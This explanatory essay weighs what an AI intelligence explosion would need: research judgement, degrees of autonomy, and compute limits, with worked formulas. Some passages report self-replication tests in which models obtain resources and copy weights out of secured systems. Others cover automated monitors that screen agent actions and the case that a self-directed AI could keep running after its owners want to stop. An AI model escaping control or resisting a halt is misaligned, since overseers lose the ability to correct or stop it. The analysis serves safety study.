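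### Whether narrow progress could find what is missing

One reply is that AI research doesn't need much brilliance. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Research judgement may also be an ordinary capability that AI acquires in time, as it learned to explain jokes. That comparison doesn't identify a way to train judgement, however, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether present methods could produce it.

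A different reply is that something is missing, but automated research will find it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level in either. But he thinks much larger versions of today's systems might automate nearly all AI research anyway, by pooling the experience of every deployed copy and frequently updating their weights. In his view, the missing breakthroughs would come soon after research had sped up dramatically.

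Even a temporary spurt could help with this. In the worked example, training becomes about nine times cheaper, so a laboratory that could afford 100 large experiments a year could now afford about 900. If one in twenty still succeeded, the laboratory would make 45 improvements a year, compared with 20 from better judgement alone. Cheap experiments can make up for poor choices, as long as the success rate doesn't fall too far and the laboratory can recognise its successes.

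Data efficiency is easier to measure than research judgement. An agent can train two small models with different learning algorithms on the same thousand examples and measure which one learns more, so the search for better algorithms could become another task with a score. A system that learned well from few examples might acquire research judgement from the limited number of projects a laboratory completes. But a learning method that works in small models may fail in large ones, as Anthropic's method of supervision partly did. Testing whether a system has learned to choose good research directions would also still require waiting for the results of the research.

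## The view that machine autonomy is the decisive condition

As long as AI can't choose good research directions, people have to choose them before each new system can be built. Those who think autonomy is decisive argue that any step left to people will eventually limit the whole process to roughly the pace of that step, however good AI becomes at the others. On this view, AI can improve as fast as its own abilities allow only when it can do every step without human help.

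That argument supports full-process autonomy, the ability to build a successor without human help. The arguments for task autonomy and for goal and resource autonomy rest on different premises, and a reader can accept any one of the three and reject the others.

### The slowest step

The argument applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of present working time that goes into steps people will continue to do at their present speed. If AI does everything else s times as fast, then:

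overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

| AI's speed on its part | People do nothing | People do 1% | People do 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 times human | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times human | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 100 | 10 |

In the last column, AI goes from ten times human speed to a thousand times, but the whole process becomes less than twice as fast.

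The feedback weakens for the same reason. When people do a tenth of the work and the AI is no faster than they are, making the AI 1% faster makes the whole process 0.9% faster. At ten times human speed the gain is 0.47%, and at a hundred times it is 0.08%. Loop strength falls as this gain shrinks, so any acceleration that depends on AI working faster eventually dies out. If people do none of the work, the gain stays at 1% however fast the AI becomes. A process with a small, fixed human share looks much like a fully automated one at first, but the human share eventually limits how fast it can go. That is the best reason for treating full-process autonomy as a threshold.

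Anthropic has already run into the problem. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, review became the bottleneck because engineers couldn't keep up. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the automated reviewer can clearly add to human review, but the test doesn't show that it could replace human reviewers.

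Actual bottlenecks may be less strict than the formula suggests. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only so far. If that other work had taken half of the engineers' time, output could at most double. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so either AI has sped up the other work too, or the extra code takes less thought per line. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

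Amdahl's law also assumes that the human share of the work is fixed, though it may shrink as AI learns to do more, and that people and machines take turns. If people can choose next month's experiments while machines run this month's, choosing adds time only if it takes longer than the experiments do.

A more basic difficulty is that the law describes how quickly a given amount of work gets done, but research can also speed up when each step yields a larger improvement. Suppose a director insists on approving every large experiment and has time for 50 a year. If each generation of AI designs experiments that yield twice the improvement of the last generation's, progress can accelerate even though the number of large experiments stays at 50 a year.

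A tenfold gain would probably be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The argument from the slowest step therefore makes full-process autonomy necessary only for an acceleration that never levels off, and only if the human share stays fixed and AI contributes nothing but speed. It doesn't make full-process autonomy sufficient, because an AI that could build its successor unaided might take two years and produce something 1% better.

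### Copies that need direction

The case for task autonomy is about numbers. A laboratory that can run a million copies of its AI doesn't have a million researchers if each copy stops every few minutes to ask what to do next. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 staff, each request for help takes ten minutes of somebody's time, and someone is always on duty:

| Each copy needs help once every | Copies one person can direct | Copies 1,000 people can direct |
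|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1,000 |
| hour | 6 | 6,000 |
| 8 hours | 48 | 48,000 |
| week | 1,008 | about a million |

Between the first row and the last, the number of working copies grows a thousandfold with no more staff or chips. Over that range, task autonomy fits the definition of a driver, since more independent copies speed up the research that produces still more independent ones. In the last row, every copy is already busy, so further independence would save the staff some time but wouldn't add workers.

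Anthropic's history is consistent with this view. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in, and it climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. The models also became better programmers over the same period, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from autonomy and how much from skill. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Time horizons have also been lengthening, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

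Task autonomy lets AI copies do more with the research ability they already have, but it isn't sufficient without that ability. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked almost unaided, yet the reviewers rejected both papers. A million copies of those agents would produce many more papers of the same poor quality.

Autonomy in each copy may not be strictly necessary either, because the help needn't come from a person. Agents at Anthropic already delegate hours of work to other agents. If one copy can answer another's questions, the laboratory can work for weeks without human help even though no single copy could. This fails when all the copies share a blind spot.

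### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

In the arguments so far, autonomy matters because it saves waiting for people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) makes the stronger claim that autonomous systems will also be more intelligent. The essay responds to a safety proposal to build only "tool AIs", which classify, predict or advise, and to have people approve and carry out every action. An "agent AI" acts for itself and learns from the results through reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that turn out well.

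Gwern's case is partly economic, since a business that lets its AI act will beat one that waits for a person to read each recommendation. It also rests on the fact that learning involves choices, such as which data to study, how long to think about a problem, what to look up and how to design the next neural network. A system that has learned to act well can also make these choices, while a tool leaves them to its users. Autonomy would then raise the quality of each round of improvement as well as its speed, and the argument from the slowest step leaves out this effect on quality.

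One can argue against this view that most of a language model's ability comes from training it to predict an enormous fixed body of text, during which the model chooses nothing. The ability to act would then be a fairly small addition. A model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next and has no access to today's date, but a simple program around it can supply a memory, a clock and the ability to run code. On this account, task autonomy requires almost nothing beyond an underlying model good enough to stay on task.

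Gwern was right about the economics, since AI companies have moved quickly from chatbots to agents. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because developers now train the same model first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning, and each stage relies on the other. Either way, the agency is modest, because an agent can pick its own training data while still working towards a score that somebody else chose.

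### Definitions that already contain autonomy

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means, and sources that use the term differently could be describing the same systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and say this hasn't happened yet. OpenAI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in present systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, which is close to the broad sense.

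Recursive self-improvement requires full-process autonomy by Favaro and Clark's definition, but this does not show that progress would be slower if people were involved. Whether an acceleration could sustain itself while people still did some of the work is a separate question, which Amdahl's law helps answer, given its assumptions, and the definition does not.

Favaro and Clark themselves expect gains to compound well before full automation. In the future they consider most likely, AI does most of the development, people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If the human share of the work is fixed, output per person can rise a hundredfold only if that share is at most 1%, and a thousandfold only if it is at most 0.1%. They also argue that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste and people kept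 the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets directions. If that fraction stayed at 5%, the compounding would stop at a factor of 20. To reach a hundredfold gain or more, the human share would have to keep shrinking, or each human decision would have to accomplish far more than it does now.

In the most radical scenario, AI builds its successors alone, which removes one limit on the pace of progress. The pace still depends on computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

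Axios reported in May 2026 that Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. That would be a landmark in full-process autonomy, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. The forecast doesn't cover how much better the successor would be or whether the one after it would arrive any sooner, and Anthropic's definition could be met before anyone knew either.

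### How autonomous AI research is now

Anthropic began to publish a measure of this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the three highest levels:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It performs large portions of a task under close human direction.
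- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, with no person involved.

Claude's 26% share for August 2026 is the proportion of work at AL4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

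AI led 26% of the work, but that figure does not measure how much faster the work went. If AI had sped up only the work it led, even to the point of taking no time, the whole would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would have taken as long as before. Any larger gain has to come from tasks on which Claude and people work together.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, note that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The first projection extends a measured trend, though a short one. There is no such trend for AL5, since Anthropic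 hasn't found any area of its work at that level. The last step, from human supervision to no human involvement, may be much easier or much harder than the earlier ones.

These figures are Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrated its own contribution would raise the index.

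The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. Staff said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interprets METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training without people, in a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

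Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, a doubling of the pace with no fully autonomous work counts against the view that little can happen before full autonomy. METR (2026) had already objected in May, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

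OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" is more modest than the name suggests. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, so counting failures too, the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. The system has a fair amount of task autonomy but is well short of full-process autonomy.

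How much of the work people do depends on more than the machines' ability. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. Mint reports that the monitor covered more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Anthropic removed human review of each decision by choosing to trust a monitor. At ten seconds per decision, that review would have required about 17,000 full-time reviewers.

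### Aims and resources of its own

The case for goal and resource autonomy starts from motivation. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky believes that almost any goal gives a system a reason to want more ability. If so, a system that pursued its own goals would seldom lack motivation. It also would not stop because its owner ran out of money or lost interest.

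*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to systems that start with no aims. In its example, the controller of a tool AI asks it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually capable and might be able to improve itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI improve itself and act. The post calls this a "somewhat weaker argument" than a similar one about other systems. It also has an obvious gap, because the controller can read the plan and refuse.

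Resource autonomy could also strengthen the feedback. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the loop strength in Jones's model is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the loop strength is 0.8, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. But if every 1% improvement in software also lets the system earn or seize 0.5% more computing power, research rises by 1.5% instead of 1%. The loop strength becomes 1 + (0.6 × 1.5) − 0.8 = 1.1, and progress accelerates because computing power now grows with the software.

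The calculation gives the same result, however, if the AI's owner buys the chips with the money the AI has earned. AI companies already spend their revenue this way, and competition gives them a motive to continue. They can also sign contracts and build data centres, which an escaped AI would find difficult. A self-directed system could persist when its owners wanted to stop, so autonomy matters a great deal for whether people could halt an explosion, but much less for whether one could start.

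Having its own aims might even slow a system down, because it would have reason to hesitate before building a more powerful successor that might not share them. Favaro and Clark raise the related possibility that models would be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't work out how to keep their successors aligned.

The most systematic evidence on resource autonomy comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues divided self-replication into obtaining money and other resources, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copy running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 on the hardest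 versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing banks' and cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Those models are now well over a year old, and their successors would probably do better. But the scores were for separate skills in controlled settings, and one success in ten attempts is a lenient standard for a system that has to complete every step without being caught. If each of four steps succeeds half the time, all four succeed in about one attempt in 16.

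None of the tasks asked a model to build a better model. An escaped copy is exactly as capable as the original, and making a thousand copies doesn't make any of them more capable. The copies could try to do research together, but they would need enough computing power for experiments and training, probably on scattered machines, which are poorly suited to large training runs. An automated laboratory would use some of the same skills, such as setting up servers and keeping programs running for weeks, but it could work through its owner's account and wouldn't need to steal its own weights or deceive a bank.

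## The view that an explosion can come while people still do part of the work

An automated laboratory that runs on its owner's computers and works towards its owner's target doesn't need aims or resources of its own. Those who think an intelligence explosion doesn't require autonomy also argue that the AI in such a laboratory needn't be a single agent, and that people could keep doing some of the work without stopping the acceleration.

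### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI development task by task. Building AI involves many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that is good at everything, so a different AI service could do each one. The services would create a feedback loop by helping to improve one another, with none working on itself.

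Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate a system's learning from its work. A released system can stay fixed while a central development service collects the experience of many copies, trains an improved version, tests it and sends it out. Whatever builds the new version needn't change either. It's natural to picture an improving machine as one that changes itself as it works, because people learn and work with the same brain.

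He also argues that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a set of services and no more useful. Its designers would have to automate the same research tasks, and they would also have to make the agent tightly integrated and able to act in the world by itself. A laboratory that already had the services could build such an agent, but the agent would be a product of the explosion rather than its cause.

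This is a strong argument against requiring goal and resource autonomy. It is not an argument against requiring full-process autonomy, because Drexler expects automation to extend to nearly every task in AI research. A group of services that could together carry out every step would have full-process autonomy, even if no single service had it.

AI companies have since taken a somewhat different route, giving many of these tasks to copies of one general model instead of building a separate system for each. Drexler's argument mostly still holds, since a copy that speeds up a piece of training code on request and then stops is still providing a bounded service. It is harder to say who would connect the tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled individual pieces of engineering well but made poor decisions about the project as a whole, such as when to drop an approach. If nobody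 can turn those decisions into bounded tasks, a collection of services couldn't make them, and people would have to.

### A system that answers questions

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building AI without agency. They foresee their design, "Scientist AI", being used as a research tool for building even smarter AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. To keep the system from developing aims, they suggest giving it a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or limiting it to hypothetical questions. The system should then have no incentive to influence what people do with its answers.

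Such a system could contribute to the feedback with almost no task autonomy. Suppose a laboratory's staff learn something from only one in ten of their experiments, and the system can predict which ones those will be. If the staff have enough ideas to choose from, they could learn up to ten times as much from the same number of experiments. They could then use some of what they learned to build a better predictor.

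People or ordinary programs would still have to run the experiments, so their pace would eventually matter. The design is also only a proposal. Gwern argues that a system learns better when it chooses its own data and experiments, which is a reason to expect an agent to outperform this design. Bengio and colleagues recommend the design for its safety rather than its speed. If the design worked, it would show that AI can help build better AI without goal autonomy, but not that the help is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

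### Research that AI could do and research that it does

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that is automatable from research that companies have automated. They define AI research as automatable when AI can, by itself and at the same cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. People might still do the work after that point because companies are slow to change or regulation requires it.

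Automatability differs from full-process autonomy because it includes a condition about cost. A system that could build its successor unaided, but at ten times the cost of a human team, would have full-process autonomy but wouldn't make AI research automatable in this sense.

The distinction also shows why the presence of people alone can't settle the question. Suppose a law requires an employee to sign a form before each new model goes into use, and she always signs within a minute. The process would no longer be fully automated, but it would be barely slower.

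Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require the work to be automated, or even automatable. The test holds the number of researchers fixed but doesn't set it to zero, so people can do any part of the work as long as the loop strength stays above 1.

### How much a small human share holds back

Under Amdahl's law, research can never go more than ten times as fast if people keep a tenth of the work. The limit in Tadepalli's model is usually much higher. With an unlimited supply of AI labour, the most research a laboratory could do, as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone, is:

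ceiling = h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here h is the human-only share, and σ measures how far tasks can replace one another. The table gives the ceiling for several values.

| Human-only share | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The figure of 366 is the product of two factors. When AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks, the staff can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. If σ is 0, the total gain is tenfold. If σ is 0.61, the abundant AI work on the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage of human labour on the rest, which multiplies the gain by a further factor of about 37.

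These numbers are ceilings, and actual research could stay far below them. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers, a human-only share of 1% and a σ of 0.61 has a ceiling equivalent to about 130 million researchers, but reaching half of that would require AI that did the work of about 330 million people. AI that did the work of 900,000 people would bring total research to the equivalent of only 870,000 researchers, less than 1% of the ceiling. At that point, research is limited mainly by the amount of AI labour, so automating the last human tasks would barely help.

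The value of σ is also uncertain. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily machines and workers replace each other across the whole economy. With a human-only share of 10%, the ceiling is 100 if σ is 0.5 and about 1,070 if σ is 0.67. Estimates for research itself range from no substitution to easy substitution.

In Tadepalli's model, the human share of the work keeps shrinking, so it doesn't impose a fixed ceiling as a constant share would. At the central estimates, the share is divided by about 2.5 each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. A share of 10% would fall to 3.9%, then 1.6%, then 0.6% over three doublings, and would never reach zero.

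The ceiling rises about elevenfold each time, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep up with ideas getting harder to find. Even if σ were 0, the ceiling would rise about 2.5-fold. An explosion is therefore possible while people still do some of the work, as long as AI labour also becomes cheaper fast enough to make use of the higher ceiling.

Some economists, including Philippe Aghion, have emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli's result shows that growth can be explosive while human tasks remain, if those tasks shrink fast enough. However, Tadepalli assumes the permanent human share rather than deriving it from evidence about research.

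Even under Amdahl's law, progress could double while people still did half the work, so METR's finding that the pace of improvement doubled at Anthropic doesn't show who is right.

### If the last tasks are the hardest

Companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first, so each further cut in the human share may take more progress than the one before. The share could then level off. Suppose it never falls below 5%. The laboratory could do at most 20 times as much research as its staff could do alone if σ is 0, or about 2,200 times as much if σ is 0.61.

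If λ in Jones's formula is set to 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, progress would be at most 6 times as fast in the first case and 100 times as fast in the second. The acceleration would end in both cases, but even at 6 times the speed, two years of progress would take only four months.

The smaller figure may be the better guide. The formula uses one value of σ for every task, but the last tasks left to people could also be the hardest to replace with more of other work. A laboratory might make up for a shortage of clever code by running more experiments, but no amount of code makes up for having nobody to decide what to build. If people keep mainly decisions of that kind, σ for the remaining work may be close to 0.

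Tadepalli's model also treats researchers as interchangeable, so anyone whose job AI takes over can help with the work that remains. In practice, a laboratory of 1,000 people might have 100 who are good at setting research directions. If setting directions is the tenth of the work that AI can't do, the other 900 may be of little use. Without their help, the ceiling falls from 366 to 37 when σ is 0.61, and from 10 to 1 when σ is 0, which means that automating nine-tenths of the work wouldn't increase research at all when σ is 0.

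These objections support the view that an intelligence explosion requires AI that can carry out the whole process autonomously, but not that the AI needs its own goals. They still allow a large temporary explosion, whose size would depend on how far the share of work done by people falls before levelling off.

### Delays that extra labour cannot shorten

A tiny share of the labour can still take up a large share of the time. Suppose five people in a laboratory of 1,000 must spend two weeks reviewing each new model before anyone may use it to build the next one. They are only 0.5% of the workforce, but their reviews limit the laboratory to at most 26 generations of models a year.

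Ord's analysis implies that a minimum review period of any length rules out growth to infinity in finite time. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. At 26 generations a year, gains of 10% per generation make AI about 12 times better in a year, and gains of 20% make it over 110 times better.

Review need not delay research if the two happen at the same time. Drexler divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means carrying out a step of the research, which can delay every later step. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching the process and its products so that people can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop. In the example, the five reviewers could study one model while the laboratory uses it to develop the next.

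The drawback is that a faulty model may help build its successor before anyone finds the fault. Drexler thinks that fast basic research on algorithms and training methods could still be safe, because it needn't affect the outside world directly. He expects people to be much more involved in developing products. Research is harder to keep separate from the outside world when research agents have access to the web, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

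Drexler's answer also concedes something to the other side, because if people only guide and monitor, the inner research loop runs without them, and the AI has full-process autonomy for at least that part of development. He shows that human oversight needn't slow an explosion, but not that people could keep doing essential steps without slowing it.

### Competition to remove people

A company that keeps people in its research process may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't make full-process autonomy necessary for an explosion, which could begin with people involved and speed up when companies removed them. Competition could, however, lead companies to automate all the research they can. It might even lead a company to drop its reviewers before AI could do their job equally well.

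How much a company would gain from automating its last human tasks depends on how easily other work can substitute for them, which Tadepalli's model measures with σ. Suppose 1,000 researchers work with AI that does the work of 90,000, and the human-only share is 10%. If σ is 0.61, their total research equals the work of 64,000 researchers, and AI that could do every task would raise that to about 91,000, a gain of roughly 40%. If σ is 0, the total is 10,000, and full automation would raise it about ninefold.

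Once the human-only share falls to 1%, total research is 91,000 in both cases, and automating the rest adds nothing until the supply of AI labour grows. The pressure to automate the last few tasks could therefore be weak, at least for a while. But the model doesn't include waiting time, and a two-week review delays a company by two weeks no matter how few people do it.

Drexler expects competition to push people to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines, as in missile defence and financial trading, but thinks people will keep making the strategic ones. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. Giving up that choice would save little time and increase the risk of an outcome nobody wanted.

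Setting research priorities fits this description well, since a laboratory might do it once a month. People would keep goal autonomy even if AI did everything else. The arrangement depends on people being able to tell good options from bad ones. If research directions become too difficult for anyone to judge, human choices will contribute little to the result, and a company under pressure will have less reason to wait for them.

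## The view that computing power and elapsed time set the limit

Some researchers conclude that no machine capability is sufficient for an intelligence explosion, whether general intelligence, research judgement or full-process autonomy. However clever an AI becomes, it has to test its ideas, and every test takes computing power and time, as does training each new model. This would remain true in a laboratory that took people out of every decision. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, also list limits on computing power and data among the factors that may slow software progress.

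### Whether thought can replace experiments

Suppose the AI workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed. The extra researchers could design each experiment more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them. Whether this makes up for the missing chips depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. (Tadepalli's σ measures the same thing between different research tasks.)

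Call this elasticity s. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both set to 1 at the start, and suppose that the two matter equally at first. Then:

research = [0.5 × K^((s−1)/s) + 0.5 × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

When s is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research the laboratory does, relative to the start, if labour grows and K stays at 1.

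| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that an elasticity this low would be enough to make an explosion driven by software alone fizzle out. In the table, unlimited labour would raise research only fivefold at that elasticity. With λ at 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, progress would be 2.6 times as fast.

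Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, though. The formula treats chips and labour alike, so at 0.7 an unlimited supply of chips would also raise the research of a fixed staff only fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is at least a millionfold in a decade. Staff have grown more slowly, so if computing power for experiments kept pace with training, the formula implies that companies have wasted most of it. A natural explanation is that useful experiments have grown too. Tests on small models may not predict how large ones behave, so a company may need far more computing power to run the same number of informative tests.

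Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They inferred the elasticity from how companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily swap one for the other will use much more computing power per employee. If the relative price halves and the company uses four times as much computing power per employee, s is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, s is 0.5.

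When they measured experiments in raw computing power, they estimated s at 2.58, well above 1. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its leading models, they estimated s at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative s, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

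The two versions disagree because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. In a hypothetical example, if a unit of computing becomes 100 times cheaper but a leading model needs 10,000 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times more. In the first version, companies bought so much more of the cheaper computing that its share of their spending rose, which is a sign that they could easily substitute it for staff. In the second, computing's share rose while experiments were becoming more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that companies couldn't replace experiments with staff.

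In their model, the loop strength depends heavily on s. When s is above 1, the loop strength approaches the 1 + λ − β of Jones's model, which is 1.1 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. With the same values, it is 0.8 when s is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight. When s is below 1, extra labour eventually stops making a difference, and the loop strength falls towards 1 − β, or 0.5. The loop strength could then stay above 1 only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

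Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio in one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how computing prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating the prices differently lowered the estimate from 2.58, which is above the threshold, to 0.89, which is below it.

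Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio very different from one to three. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't affect either value of s, but a ratio that changed over time would. Tadepalli also leaves the question open, because Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers.

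### Algorithms that pay off at scale

The second estimate would be more accurate if important discoveries showed their value only in large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in the history of language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

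Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

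Most of the missing factor seems to come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolated from these results, the advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and about 352-fold at 2023 budgets. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct.

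By these figures, the Transformer's advantage grew more than fourfold after 2017 simply because companies trained larger models. A company that had stopped adding computing power that year would have missed this gain, yet the usual statistics count it as algorithmic progress. This is another reason to suspect that estimates of the returns to research are too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

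The figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering.

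In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what dependence on scale could mean for an explosion. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. They consider this formula instead:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T.

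| Quality of algorithms | Capability with 100 units of training computing | Capability with 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

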